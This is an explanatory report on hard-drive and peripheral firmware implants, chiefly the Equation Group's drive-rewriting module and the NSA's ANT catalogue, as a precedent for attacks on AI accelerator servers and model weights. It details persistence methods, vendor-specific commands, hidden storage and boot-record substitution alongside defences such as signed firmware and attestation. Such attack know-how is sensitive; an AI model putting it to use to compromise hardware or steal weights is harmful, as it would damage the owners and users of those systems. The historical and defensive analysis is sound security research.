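# Hard-drive and peripheral firmware implants as a precedent for attacks on AI accelerators

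## What is device firmware, and why would an attacker hide in it?

Firmware is the program that runs on a device's own processor, while the operating system and applications run on the computer's main processor. Hard drives, network cards and graphics chips all have firmware. A firmware implant is unauthorised code in that program. Because the code is stored inside the device and not among the files on the disk, it can survive reboots, a disk wipe and a fresh installation of the operating system. This ability is called persistence. In the best-documented case, the Russian security company Kaspersky (2015) found that an espionage group it called the Equation Group could rewrite the firmware of twelve categories of hard drive.

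AI companies now fill data centres with servers built around accelerators, chips for AI computation that are usually GPUs (graphics processing units). These servers handle model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and contain many devices with their own firmware. The hard-drive case is therefore a possible precedent for attacks on AI hardware, though its relevance depends on what an implant needs in order to work.

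### The small computers inside a server

Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, draft guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote that a system may contain "tens or hundreds" of microcontrollers, small single-chip computers with programmable firmware. His list of devices includes the drives, the GPU and the network interface card (NIC), which connects a server to the network. It also includes the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control a server remotely, even when its operating system is not running. Some power supplies and fans have a microcontroller too.

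*Drive Firmware Security*, by the pseudonymous researcher trulycrisp, describes a drive as a mini computer inside a computer, with a processor, working memory and a minimal operating system. When the power comes on, the processor runs a short program fixed in read-only memory, which loads the main firmware from permanent storage. The host computer then addresses its data by block number, and the drive's firmware translates each number into a physical location on the disk or flash chips. The System Area, the part of a drive reserved for its own firmware and settings, lies outside the block numbers that the host's operating system can normally use.

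Device makers build in undocumented instructions, called vendor-specific commands, for factory or repair use. According to trulycrisp, every modern drive has some. These commands can give access to the controller's memory and to the physical storage that block numbers map to. Current drives generally require passing a cryptographic challenge before the sensitive ones can be used.

### How an update reaches a device

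Manufacturers issue firmware updates to fix faults, and an attacker can install an implant the same way. To update a solid-state drive in an AI server, for example, an administrator runs a utility on the server that sends the new firmware image to the drive. The drive stores the image and starts running the new version after a power cycle. Lenovo gives its customers this procedure.

The drive can check the image before storing it. Microchip's *Protecting the Storage Platform Through Measurement and Attestation Part 5* describes a design in which the controller first unpacks the image into temporary memory, which is lost on a restart. The controller copies the image to permanent memory only after firmware that the device already trusts has validated it. This validation relies on a digital signature. The maker signs each image with a secret private key, and the drive checks the signature with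 the matching public key. Any change to the image makes the check fail. Signed firmware is firmware that the device accepts only if it carries a valid signature. A plain checksum doesn't offer this protection, because an attacker who alters the image can recalculate the checksum.

A check at this point does not protect the stored copy. An attacker who can write to the flash chip or the System Area by another route, such as a vendor-specific command, bypasses the check. Some devices therefore check the firmware again at every start. According to Sandisk's *Protect Your Drive*, each stage of the start-up code in the company's enterprise drives verifies the next before handing over control. The first stage has no earlier stage to verify it. The hardware component that performs this first step is called the root of trust, and all later firmware checks depend on its checks. One server may need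 several roots of trust because, as Myerson points out, a disk controller can have its own microcontroller and firmware, separate from the host's.

Even if a device checks signatures correctly, an attacker can reinstall an old firmware version with a known flaw and exploit it, because the old version's signature is still valid. This is called rollback, and a device can prevent it by refusing versions below a recorded minimum. Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193* quotes a NIST author as saying that the agency's earlier guidelines for BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor, recommended rollback protection but did not require it.

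Signature checks also apply only when a device stores or loads code. In *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*, Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues observed that a flaw in running firmware could let an attacker alter that firmware in memory without using the update mechanism. They found no modern defences against such exploits in the drives they analysed. Code planted this way disappears when the power goes off, unless the attacker can also store it somewhere the start-up check does not cover.

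Attestation lets an owner check what firmware a device is currently running. The device produces a cryptographically signed report of its firmware, and the owner compares the report with the values expected for the genuine version. The report can be trusted only if it comes from a part of the device that an implant cannot control, since infected firmware could otherwise report the original version. Hard drives in 2015 had this weakness. Computers had to go through a drive's existing firmware both to check that firmware and to replace it, so in Kaspersky's assessment they could not reliably verify a suspect drive.

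AI servers have another update route through the BMC. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* describes sending a single package to the BMC's network address to update the GPU firmware, the switch chips between the GPUs and their root-of-trust chips in parallel. An attacker who controlled the BMC could send an image to all of these parts at once, but whether each part accepted it would depend on that part's checks. Here too, installing firmware does not activate it. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, the GPU components need a cold restart before new firmware takes effect, and the root-of-trust chips need a complete loss of mains power.

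### What an implant needs

To use an implant, an attacker needs access to the device, a way to write the code into it, and a way to make the code run. The code must also do something useful for the attacker and persist on the device. The ordinary commercial drive that Zaddach and colleagues modified illustrates each of these requirements.

An attacker can gain access with common malware, without going near the factory. Researchers have described a scenario in which a malicious email attachment infects the computer, giving the malware the administrator rights it needs to reach the drive. They also pointed to hosting companies, where someone could rent a server, infect its drive and return it, leaving the next customer with the infected machine. Interdiction, the interception of equipment in transit to tamper with it before delivery, gives an attacker earlier access to the device but requires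 a physical operation.

To write their firmware to the drive, the team worked out the format of the maker's update files and built a file containing the original firmware plus their addition. The maker's update tool could install it. This would fail on a drive that properly enforces signatures, where an attacker would need a flaw in the signature check, a stolen signing key or physical access to the hardware.

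The modified drive loads its main firmware from the System Area at every start, so any code added to that firmware also runs at every start, but on the drive's own processor. To run code on the computer's main processor, an attacker can use boot-record substitution, in which the drive hands the computer the attacker's start-up code in place of the real first sector. An attacker could use NICs and GPUs in a similar way because, as Regenscheid explains, they may carry a small program that the main processor loads and executes while the server starts. However, once malicious code enters main memory, tools that check the operating system's integrity have a chance of detecting it.

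Zaddach and colleagues kept their implant inside the drive, where it could replace data on its way to the disk. Write speed fell from 37.91 to 37.57 megabytes per second, a smaller difference than they saw when they changed the cable. They then showed how an outsider might use such a drive to read a web server's disk. The attacker posts a forum comment containing a hidden request, the drive overwrites the comment with data from elsewhere on the disk, and the attacker reads the comment back. Fetching the server's password file took 40 seconds on average. The team ran that test on an emulated drive because the real one became unstable when the implant read several blocks in a row. The experiment showed that the method works, but the team did not have an attack ready to use on a real drive.

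An implant in a drive's firmware survives reformatting and operating system reinstallation with almost no extra effort, because these change only the blocks that the computer can address, and the firmware is stored elsewhere. A genuine firmware update can remove the implant by overwriting the modified firmware, but that firmware also carries out the update and might interfere with it. Replacing the drive removes the implant, and Kaspersky considered it easier and cheaper to discard a suspect drive than to try to clean it.

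### What the attacker gains and pays

Attackers hide in firmware mainly to keep their access to a computer, since most have simpler ways to break in. An organisation that discovers an intrusion will often wipe and rebuild the affected machines, but an implant in a drive's firmware can survive this and infect the new installation from its first start. The implant is also very hard to detect, because antivirus and forensic software run on the main processor and receive only what the device's firmware returns, which can leave the implant out.

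The device's position on the data path is itself valuable to an attacker. Everything the computer stores goes through the drive, and everything it sends or receives goes through the NIC. Regenscheid lists data theft and traffic interception among the possible consequences of a compromised NIC. Encryption makes this position less valuable, provided that the main processor encrypts the data first and keeps the keys out of the device's reach. But many devices can read and write main memory directly, without involving the processor, and Zaddach and colleagues warned that a malicious drive could use this access to collect the encryption keys. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can confine each device to its own region of memory. When Zaddach and colleagues wrote, many computers had an IOMMU, but few had it switched on.

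Achieving these gains takes a good deal of specialised labour. Firmware is specific to its hardware, so an implant for one product will not run on another without adaptation. Kaspersky said development took months and millions in investment, and argued that new drive models appear too quickly for any group to cover them all. Zaddach and colleagues, however, expected that moving a backdoor between models from the same maker would take limited work. At the time, two makers, Seagate and Western Digital, accounted for almost 90 per cent of drives.

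The attacker also risks breaking the device. Regenscheid notes that a successful attack on firmware can leave a system inoperable until the original manufacturer reprograms it. A saboteur may want that, but a spy loses access to the device and may draw attention to the intrusion.

An attacker can lose the use of a tool once it is discovered. Researchers who obtain a copy can publish how it works, as trulycrisp has done in detail for one version of the Equation Group's installer. Manufacturers can then block the same method in new products, and other victims can search for the same traces. An attacker therefore has good reason to save such a tool for a few important targets. Consistent with this, Kaspersky found that the hard-drive module was extremely rare on victims' machines.

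### The parts of an AI server

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 separately versioned firmware entries for a single AI server, not all of them from NVIDIA. The guide for an older generation, *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2*, includes components from Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung, Micron and Kioxia, so the owner of one server depends on the firmware practices of at least seven companies. The parts below matter most to an attacker who wants model weights or control of the machine.

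| Part | Function | Data that pass through it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Performs the AI computation | Model weights, training data or users' requests, and results |
| Switch chips between GPUs | Connect the GPUs within a server | Intermediate results and portions of the weights |
| NIC | Connects the server to other servers and to storage | The same material when a model spans several servers, and weights on their way to or from storage |
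| Drives | Hold the operating system and local files | Start-up code, logs, and any saved copies of the weights |
| BMC | Remote administration | Firmware images, power commands and administrators' credentials; normally no model data |
| BIOS | Starts the main processor | Little bulk data, but it runs before the operating system |

According to NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* (2026), the ConnectX-8 NIC carries 800 gigabits per second and can also switch traffic inside GPU systems. In a server built that way, data may cross the NIC without leaving the machine.

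A device's firmware cannot always reach the data that passes through the device. On the drive that Zaddach and colleagues modified, the firmware managed the blocks waiting to be written to the disk, so an implant could alter them first. In a GPU, thousands of arithmetic units process the weights, while separate microcontrollers start and manage the chip. How much of the GPU's memory those microcontrollers can read depends on the design. Fast NICs likewise move most traffic through dedicated circuits. A drive implant is therefore weaker evidence that an attacker could steal weights through a GPU than the shared word "firmware" might suggest.

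At least one group of attackers has judged device firmware to be worth years of specialised effort. A similar attacker might now make the same judgement about the GPUs and NICs in AI clusters. That depends on whether the five requirements are harder to meet there than on a 2010 hard drive, and on whether the attacker could get the model weights more easily by another route.

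## What did the Equation Group's hard-drive module do?

The module was a Windows program file, nls_933w.dll, that the Equation Group used on computers it had already broken into. It could rewrite a hard drive's firmware, and store and fetch data in a part of the drive hidden from Windows. Kaspersky described two versions in February 2015, and other analysts have since examined the earlier one more closely. None of them has published the firmware that the group put into the drives, so they have inferred most of what they say about the implant from the tool that installed it.

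### The group and its victims

Kaspersky's report *Equation Group* (2015) traces the group's operations back to 2001 and perhaps to 1996. Kaspersky named the group for its liking for encryption. It did not say who ran the group, though leaked documents link the group's tools to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

Kaspersky came across the Equation Group while studying Regin, an espionage program, on a computer in the Middle East. Four other known groups had infected the same computer, and one piece of malware on it belonged to none of them. Kaspersky then found the rest of the Equation Group's tools by searching for similar code and shared servers.

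Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the Equation Group's malware in over 30 countries, including Iran, Russia, Syria and Afghanistan. The victims included governments, telecoms and energy companies, nuclear researchers, armed forces, banks, Islamic activists and scholars, and companies developing encryption. Many of the infected machines were servers, often the domain controllers that manage logins for a whole organisation. Because the malware could delete itself, Kaspersky assumed the true total over the years was probably in the tens of thousands. The hard-drive module reached only a tiny share of the victims.

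The group got into computers through infected USB sticks, malicious web pages and a self-spreading worm. It also seems to have used interdiction, which means tampering with goods in transit. After a scientific conference in Houston, some participants received a disc of conference material by post, and the disc tried to install the group's malware when they opened it. Kaspersky did not know how the group had tampered with the discs. An operator could use the hard-drive module on any infected computer with a suitable drive, so the module did not depend on this kind of physical access.

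### Where the module fitted into the group's malware

The operators first infected a new victim with DoubleFantasy, a small program that identified the victim and kept a backdoor open. They could remove it if the victim was of no interest. Otherwise, they installed a full espionage platform, either EquationDrug, which the group developed from 2003, or its successor GrayFish, which dates from 2008 onwards.

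EquationDrug consisted of a core program and a set of plugins, each with its own number so that other parts of the platform could find and use it. Kaspersky's technical report of March 2015 lists plugins for recording keystrokes, intercepting network traffic and collecting saved passwords. Some of these were built into the core, but the hard-drive module was a separate file that an operator had to choose to add. The Chinese security company Antiy later studied files leaked in January 2017. Its *Analysis of the Equation Group's EQUATION DRUG Platform* treats EquationDrug and GrayFish as stages in the development of one plugin platform.

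GrayFish could already survive a restart because it put its own code into the boot record, the first code the computer loads from the disk, and from there controlled each stage of the Windows start-up. It kept its programs and stolen data encrypted in the Windows registry, the system's settings database, and left no malicious program files on the disk. But the boot record and the registry occupy ordinary disk blocks, so wiping the whole disk would remove them. The group could keep a foothold outside those blocks by rewriting the drive's firmware.

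Antiy's *A Trojan That Modifies Hard Drive Firmware* (2015) argued that the malicious firmware's main purpose was to lie dormant for a long time, while the group's working tools remained on the computer and could fetch further modules over the network. On this view, a drive implant can leave the spying to the rest of the malware and needs to do little more than restart it after someone has cleaned the machine.

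### Version 3.0.1 and version 4.2.0

Kaspersky recovered version 3.0.1 of the module from EquationDrug and version 4.2.0 from GrayFish. It used the names and checks in the code to categorize the drives that each version could reprogram.

| | Version 3.0.1 | Version 4.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation date in the file | 15 June 2010 | 14 May 2013 |
| Platform | EquationDrug | GrayFish |
| Drive categories | 6 | 12 |
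| Makers and brands | Maxtor, Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung | The same four, plus Hitachi and IBM, Toshiba, Micron, OCZ, OWC, Corsair and Mushkin |
| Solid-state drives | None identified | Some, including Micron and OCZ models |
| Sample available to the public | Yes | No |

A category is a family of drives that the module handles in the same way, and one maker can have several. In version 3.0.1, trulycrisp found one family each for Maxtor and Samsung and two each for Seagate and Western Digital. The newer Western Digital family used Marvell controllers, whereas earlier drives had generally used Western Digital's own. The module therefore needed different commands for drives of the same brand.

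The dates come from a timestamp that the programming tools write into each file, and a developer can change it. Someone apparently changed the timestamp of the small driver that accompanies version 3.0.1. It is from August 2001, but trulycrisp found that the driver was built with tools released in February 2002. The module's own June 2010 date fits the rest of its contents and may be genuine.

In about three years, the group doubled the number of drive families it could attack and added solid-state drives. Only version 3.0.1 is publicly available, so Kaspersky is the sole source for the details of version 4.2.0.

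### How an operator rewrote a drive's firmware

The fullest account of the module in operation comes from trulycrisp, who tested version 3.0.1 on a Western Digital laptop drive made in April 2010, two months before the module's compilation date. The module carried out one small operation at a time, such as reading from or writing to the System Area, and sent back the result. It did not infect a drive automatically; the group's operators, or software on its servers, made most of the decisions about what to do next.

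The first operation installed the driver, which ran in the Windows kernel and passed commands to the drive. The operator could then list the computer's drives and pick one by its serial number. The module identified the drive's family by comparing its model name, manufacturer's identifier and some manufacturer-defined fields with the values expected for each family in turn.

On Western Digital drives, the module also tested whether it could unlock the vendor-specific commands. On the test drive, one fixed command was enough. The module then sent its requests through a channel that the drive normally uses for health data. An internal Western Digital manual from 2006 describes most of the commands it used. Western Digital now says, in *Protect Your Drive*, that the special commands it uses to manufacture its enterprise drives work only inside its own facility, only once, and only on the drive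 with a given serial number.

Once the commands were unlocked, the operators could copy the drive's existing firmware. The module read up to 256 kilobytes from the flash chip on the circuit board, then looked for 29 sections of firmware, settings and logs in the System Area. It read all 24 that were on the test drive. It packed the data into an encrypted file. The operators presumably used such copies to prepare a modified version that matched the victim's drive.

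To install an implant, an operator would send back a file in the same general format. The module decrypted it and wrote each firmware section to the System Area, and the drive would load it from there in normal use. The file could also carry a payload and settings for the implant. The module rejected any file that contained an image of the flash chip, so on this family the group probably changed only the sections in the System Area. An operator could also remove a section from the drive's directory, though its contents stayed on the disk. trulycrisp calls this only the likely method of installation, because the public sample includes no firmware to install.

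Seagate drives seem to have required less specialised access. In Kaspersky's account, the module sent them the standard command that a manufacturer's own update program uses, along with data whose purpose was unclear. Kaspersky could recover the module without recovering an implant because the module received the new firmware from outside, sometimes in compressed form.

The group did not need a programming error in the drive for any of this. Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, told Threatpost that the weakness was in the design, because the drives did not adequately control who could update their firmware. To fix it, a maker would have had to change how its drives decided which firmware to accept.

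### The hidden store

The module's second function was to manage a hidden store in the System Area, which trulycrisp describes as something like a small file system. The store can occupy several separate areas of the disk, which the module joins into one continuous space. A header lists those areas and records each item's starting position and length. An item can be up to about 33.5 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the drive's capacity but enough for a substantial program or a collection of documents.

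Only two kinds of item in the store can be larger than a few sectors. The module reads and writes one of them without interpreting its contents, so the operators probably used that kind to hide any data they wanted to keep. The data could have been stolen files or spare copies of their tools, but the code does not show which.

The other large item is closely tied to the implant's settings and to firmware installation, so trulycrisp thinks it most likely held the start-up code for boot-record substitution. That code would run before Windows and could reinstall the group's other malware even after the owner wiped the disk, because the implant and its payload would still be in the System Area.

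The substitution would have happened in the missing firmware, so no analyst has seen it. Kaspersky said only that the firmware could theoretically reinfect the boot area. A page from a leaked NSA catalogue gives the idea some outside support, since it describes IRATEMONK, a hard-drive firmware implant that works by boot-record substitution. The method also suits GrayFish, which started from the boot record.

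The hidden store has the same format on every drive family. Each family has its own versions of three basic operations, which read from a physical location on the disk, write to one, and find the store's header. The code built on these operations is shared. To support a new family, the developers could write these operations, along with code to recognise the drive and load its firmware, without changing the rest of the module. They also needed a separate implant for the new drive's processor and firmware, and the shared code did not reduce that work.

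### A correction to Kaspersky's account

One step the module performed on Western Digital drives seems to have a different purpose from the one Kaspersky's description suggests. Kaspersky noticed that the module searched data from the drive for instructions that make a processor do nothing, and used the result in later writes. Because Kaspersky mentioned this while explaining how the module rewrote firmware, a reader could easily conclude that the module was looking for a place to patch. An attacker can replace an idle instruction with a jump to malicious code without disturbing anything around it.

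By following the code further, trulycrisp reached another explanation. The data come from the working memory of the drive's controller and begin with a table of instructions that tell the processor where to go when certain events occur. One entry in the table is unused and, in ordinary firmware, contains an idle instruction. The module compares this entry with four idle instructions. The one it finds determines where nearby it reads a number, which it treats as the physical location of the hidden store's header.

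There is no reason for factory firmware to contain such a number, because the hidden store belongs to the attackers and only their tool uses the number's format. None of the module's checks succeeded on the unmodified test drive, although one came close. The module therefore appears to check for an existing implant. The implant leaves the address of its store in an unused part of memory, and the choice of idle instruction indicates where that address is.

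This is the better explanation because it accounts for what the module does with the number, and because the code for every other drive family includes an operation with the same purpose. However, trulycrisp tested only one drive, which was clean, so it could not confirm that the checks succeed on an infected one. If the explanation is right, the four alternatives suggest that the group had several forms of its Western Digital implant by June 2010, so this was probably not its first attempt. In that case, an investigator could in principle run the same checks on a suspect drive of this family, and a match would be strong evidence of infection.

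### What Antiy and Seeker confirmed

Antiy began its own investigation on 18 February 2015, two days after Kaspersky's announcement, and finished the first version of its report on 4 March. Its analysts admitted that they had little experience with hard-drive firmware and that progress was very slow. They confirmed that the module unpacks a driver, that the driver can distinguish types of disk controller, and that the module uses the driver to request the drive's identification data. They had not yet worked out most of the driver's other functions or traced the firmware-writing process.

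For the later stages, Antiy reasoned from how drives work. Using an open design for a solid-state drive as its example, it explained how modified firmware could wait for the computer to read a particular sector and then change the data in the drive's temporary memory, so that the computer would receive something different from what was stored on the disk. Boot-record substitution needs this ability, but Antiy showed only that a drive could do this, not that the Equation Group's implant did.

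A more recent analysis had similar limits. Seeker, an independent analyst in China, spent more than two months on version 3.0.1 and described the work in *Analysis of Equation Group's nls_933w.dll* (2025). Seeker ran the module in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a simulated drive. The module requested the drive's model name, compared it with a Western Digital prefix and stopped when the two did not match. Seeker also decoded the drive makers' names hidden in the file, which match Kaspersky's list.

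Seeker concluded from the module's behavior that the group had designed it for an operator to deploy by hand through a separate loading program. This agrees with trulycrisp's finding that the group controlled each operation remotely. Seeker's reasons are less convincing. One was that the module's functions have no names, which Seeker took for a trick to frustrate analysts. But Kaspersky reports that EquationDrug's core calls all its plugins' functions by number, so the module didn't need names.

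Seeker also found that the module tried to save its driver under an invalid path, and interpreted this as a deliberate decoy. According to trulycrisp, EquationDrug first has to call a function that decrypts text the module uses. Seeker did not have the original loading program, so this step may have been incomplete, which could be a simpler explanation for the invalid path.

The analysts agree on how the module reaches a drive and identifies it. Only Kaspersky and trulycrisp have described in any detail how it writes firmware, and only trulycrisp reports a test on a real drive.

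### What the missing firmware leaves unknown

Kamluk told Threatpost that the module's code was not especially sophisticated. The difficult part was the reprogrammed firmware, but he said, "we don't have the firmware itself". Kaspersky also wrote that it did not know what the modified firmware did.

The module shows that the group expected an implant to maintain a hidden store and probably to supply start-up code, but not whether the implant did anything else. An implant might have copied documents as the computer saved them, or altered files on their way to the disk. Zaddach and colleagues demonstrated that drive firmware can change data in this way, but the published analyses do not show that the Equation Group did so. The hidden store has a range of item numbers that trulycrisp thinks the implant may have reserved for itself. When an operator tells the module to clear the implant's payload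 and settings, the module also erases the other stored items, except those in this range. The implant may therefore have kept data there that the public analyses cannot explain.

The implants' reliability is also unknown. The Equation Group may have tested longer to avoid the kind of instability that Zaddach and colleagues ran into, or it may have accepted that some victims' drives would fail. Without an infected drive or the group's records, no one can tell how often an installation succeeded.

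### How rarely the group used the module

Kaspersky identified only "a few" victims of the hard-drive module among the more than 500 Equation Group victims it had counted. It concluded that the group probably kept the module for its most valuable targets or for very unusual circumstances. Kamluk told Threatpost that the group also limited the module's use to avoid exposing such a valuable tool. He thought the group was probably still using it in 2015.

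Antiy also believed that operators rewrote a drive's firmware only after the malware had sent back information about the computer and they had judged the target valuable. Its customers were asking at the time whether all hard drives contained a backdoor, and the company wanted to correct that impression. It suspected that the group might also infect drives during purchase, repair or maintenance, but thought the group was unlikely to do so in large batches.

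Kaspersky's small count could understate the number of infected drives. The count is based on copies of the module found on computers, not on modified firmware found in drives. After installing an implant, an operator could delete the module and its driver, leaving antivirus programs nothing to detect until the implant restored the other malware. Kaspersky also saw only part of the group's activity, because it relied on reports from its customers' computers and on connections to a few dozen of the group's servers that Kaspersky had taken over.

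These gaps make Kaspersky's figure a minimum, but they are not evidence of widespread use. The group needed suitable firmware for each victim's drive and had to guide the installation, and it could watch most of its targets with ordinary plugins. The module's design and the few cases Kaspersky found are both consistent with a small number of carefully selected victims.

### Why owners could not check or clean their drives

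A person who suspected an infection in 2015 had no simple way to confirm it. In a reply to readers, Costin Raiu of Kaspersky said that drives had a standard method for writing firmware but none for reading it back. Antiy also failed to find a cheap method that worked without special conditions. Kamluk told Threatpost that the person should remove the drive and give it to a specialist who could extract the firmware, though he thought very few people in the world could recognise malicious code in it.

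Reading firmware back from a drive was difficult but possible. The Equation Group's module did it on Western Digital drives through vendor-specific commands, and trulycrisp notes that the manual for a commercial data-recovery tool documents many of the same firmware sections. An investigator with the right commands could therefore copy the firmware. To find an implant, the investigator would also need a genuine copy of the same version for comparison, and would have to allow for sections that differ between individual drives.

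Even then the copy might be false, since the suspect firmware itself would supply it. Reading the chip on the circuit board directly would avoid this problem for the code stored there. But Antiy points out that most modern hard disks keep the main part of their firmware in hidden sectors on the magnetic platters, so examining only the chip could miss an implant.

One reader suggested that victims could install clean firmware with publicly available tools. Raiu answered that in Kaspersky's experience this did not always help. Some areas of the firmware were not part of the update, and in one case the update failed because the drive already had the latest version. An owner also would not know whether the drive had been reinfected. Repeated rewriting wears out the memory that holds the firmware.

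The analysis of the Western Digital module helps explain Raiu's first point. The firmware on those drives is spread across many sections of the System Area, and an implant in a section that the update did not replace would survive. An update might also remove the implant but leave the hidden store. The payload would then remain on the drive, but nothing would deliver it to the computer at start-up. If EquationDrug was still running on the computer, the operators could reinstall the implant.

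## What do the leaked NSA and CIA documents show about peripheral implants?

In June 2008 the NSA listed a hard-drive implant as deployed and ready for delivery, and it offered others for servers, firewalls and routers. Leaked papers from later years describe how NSA staff tampered with equipment in transit and which drives they hoped to attack next. The CIA had a tool that ran from the firmware of a network adapter. None of these documents records how many machines either agency infected through a device's firmware.

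### The ANT catalogue

*Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2013) revealed the NSA's catalogue in the German magazine Der Spiegel on 29 December 2013. The magazine published 49 pages from 2008 and 2009. They advertise spying equipment and software to Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit. A group called ANT made the products. A typical page of the catalogue, *ANT Product Data*, describes what one product does, how to install it, its status and its price.

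The source of the leak remains unknown. Zetter (2013), writing in Wired, attributed the documents to Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor. But Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* noted that Der Spiegel had not explained how it got them. The journalist James Bamford later searched Snowden's files, found no reference to the catalogue and concluded that someone else had leaked it.

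The NSA declined to comment and has never confirmed that the pages are genuine. The best outside support came in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools for firewalls, some with names from the catalogue, including JETPLOW. Cisco confirmed that the tools exploited flaws in its firewalls, including one it hadn't known about, which makes it less likely that a forger had simply copied the names.

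### What the NSA offered

The table lists the main firmware entries and hardware that served a similar purpose. COTTONMOUTH and GODSURGE add electronics to a machine, so they are not strictly firmware implants. The NSA priced COTTONMOUTH in batches of 50, and the table gives the price per unit.

| Target | Product | Function | Delivery | Stated status | Unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives | IRATEMONK | Reinstalls malware from the drive's firmware | Remote or interdiction | Released and deployed | $0 |
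| Dell servers | DEITYBOUNCE | Reinstalls malware from the BIOS | Remote or interdiction | Released and deployed | $0 |
| HP servers | IRONCHEF | Links the BIOS to a hidden radio device | Interdiction | Ready for immediate delivery | $0 |
| Dell servers | GODSURGE | Installs malware through the processor's debugging port | Interdiction | Released and deployed | $500 |
| USB plugs | COTTONMOUTH-I | Radio link and malware delivery | Physical; route not stated | Due January 2009 | $20,300 |
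| USB sockets | COTTONMOUTH-II | Covert link to a relay hidden in the machine | Physical; route not stated | Due September 2008; needed further integration | $4,000 |
| Combined network and USB sockets | COTTONMOUTH-III | Radio link and malware delivery | Physical; route not stated | Due May 2009 | $24,960 |
| Cisco firewalls | JETPLOW | Restores malware or installs a backdoor | Remote, if other NSA malware is already present | Released and widely deployed | $0 |
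| Huawei routers | HEADWATER | Backdoor that can examine all passing traffic | Remote | Ready for deployment | Not given |
| Huawei firewalls | HALLUXWATER | Backdoor that survives system upgrades | Start-up firmware upgrade; route not stated | Has been deployed | Not given |

DEITYBOUNCE and IRONCHEF depend on System Management Mode. Infosec Institute's *A Close Look at the NSA Monitor Catalog* explains that in this mode the processor suspends everything else, including the operating system, and runs separate code with high privileges. DEITYBOUNCE worked on four Dell PowerEdge models with any of six listed BIOS versions. IRONCHEF needed a hardware device inside an HP ProLiant server. If the owner removed the agency's malware, an operator at a listening post could reach the server by radio, find out why the malware was gone and reinstall it.

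The NSA also offered a hidden card called BULLDOZER, which staff fitted to a desktop computer's PCI bus, the connection for expansion cards. A companion product, GINSU, used the card to restore malware after someone reinstalled the operating system. BULLDOZER is the closest example in the catalogue to an attack through a plug-in card, but the NSA added its own card rather than changing the firmware of the owner's cards. The catalogue's 49 pages include no implant for GPU or NIC firmware.

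Nine entries cover firewalls and routers, while only one covers hard-drive firmware. Firewalls and routers connect a network to the internet, so an implant in one can monitor or alter the traffic of everyone on that network. Some implants were very hard to remove. SCHOOLMONTANA, for certain Juniper routers, could survive replacement of the memory card that held the operating system because its code was in the BIOS. Others were more limited. FEEDTROUGH, for Juniper firewalls, checked the operating system version against a database at each start and let the firewall start normally if the version was not listed.

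### What "deployed" means

A catalogue entry is evidence that the NSA had a product to offer, or at least planned one. It is weaker evidence that anyone used the product, and how much weaker depends on the entry's wording. The catalogue distinguishes products that operators had used from those that were only available. It lists two tools for phone SIM cards as released but not deployed, and two implants for Juniper routers as still under development. "Deployed" probably means that someone had used the product at least once.

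IRATEMONK's status line, "Released / Deployed. Ready for Immediate Delivery", may be a standard phrase that the team pasted in, since it appears in identical form on the pages for DEITYBOUNCE, GINSU and two other products, all from the same team and with the same date. But the team left out "Released / Deployed" on its IRONCHEF page, which suggests that it chose the wording with some care.

Even if a "deployed" label is accurate, the implant could have been on one computer or thousands. The ANT catalog describes JETPLOW as widely deployed and two of the Juniper products as used on many targets, but it makes no such claim for IRATEMONK. Fox News repeated Der Spiegel's figures for TAO as a whole, which were 258 targets in 89 countries in the mid-2000s and 279 operations in 2010. Those totals include ordinary hacking, and no one has published a breakdown showing how many involved firmware.

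Press reports sometimes overlooked these distinctions. The Register's *How the NSA hacks PCs, phones, routers, hard disks* reported an NSA claim that an iPhone implant, DROPOUTJEEP, always succeeded, but the NSA's catalogue page listed it as still in development. The Register also wrote that IRATEMONK gave full access to a victim's data and operating system. The NSA claimed only that IRATEMONK reinstalled other malware, which did the spying.

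### IRATEMONK in detail

The IRATEMONK page is dated 20 June 2008. It describes an implant in the hard-drive firmware of desktop and laptop computers. The implant gains control by boot-record substitution. An operator uploaded the modified firmware using one of two NSA malware platforms, UNITEDRAKE or STRAITBIZARRE, together with a tool called SLICKERVICAR. The agency could do this remotely if it had already hacked the computer, or during interdiction. The next time the computer started, the substituted code delivered an installer for the agency's other malware. Operators could choose how often this happened.

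The NSA listed IRATEMONK as supporting "a variety of" drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung, so presumably it did not work on every model. The disk also had to use one of four file systems, the formats in which an operating system organises its files. Two were FAT and NTFS, which Windows uses, and the others were EXT3 and UFS, which are common on Linux and Unix systems. A drive implant's start-up code must be written for the disk's file system because it has to place the installer among the computer's files before the operating system is running.

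IRATEMONK also did not support RAID, in which a controller presents several drives to the computer as one. The controller may block the special commands an installer needs to send to a drive. It may also spread the data across the drives, so that no single drive is certain to supply the boot record. Most large servers used RAID, and the agency had DEITYBOUNCE and other BIOS implants for those.

Schneier's blog post *IRATEMONK* (2014) reproduced the page, and the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver pointed out in a comment that the method could defeat a common check, in which an investigator starts the computer from a CD and then inspects the disk's boot record. The drive would supply the malicious boot record only at a cold start and show the investigator a clean one. But a drive cannot distinguish a normal cold start from one in another computer, so an investigator who moved the drive to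 another machine might still catch the substitution.

Weaver also thought that the agency valued persistence too much, because anyone who found such an implant would immediately know who had made it, whereas malware in Windows, or only in the computer's memory, would be much easier to disown. Another reader replied that breaking into a well-protected target might have put someone's life at risk, so the agency would go to great lengths to avoid doing it twice. Both arguments suggest that these implants would be used rarely, since one that identifies its maker is worth the risk only where a second break-in would be very difficult.

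### Interdiction

IRONCHEF, GODSURGE and GINSU all depended on added hardware, so the agency needed physical access to the machine, which it got through interdiction. Zetter reported that TAO intercepted hardware on its way to customers and planted backdoors in the firmware. According to The Register, the unit could divert a laptop ordered online, tamper with it and send it on in its original packaging, but needed help from the FBI and CIA to do so.

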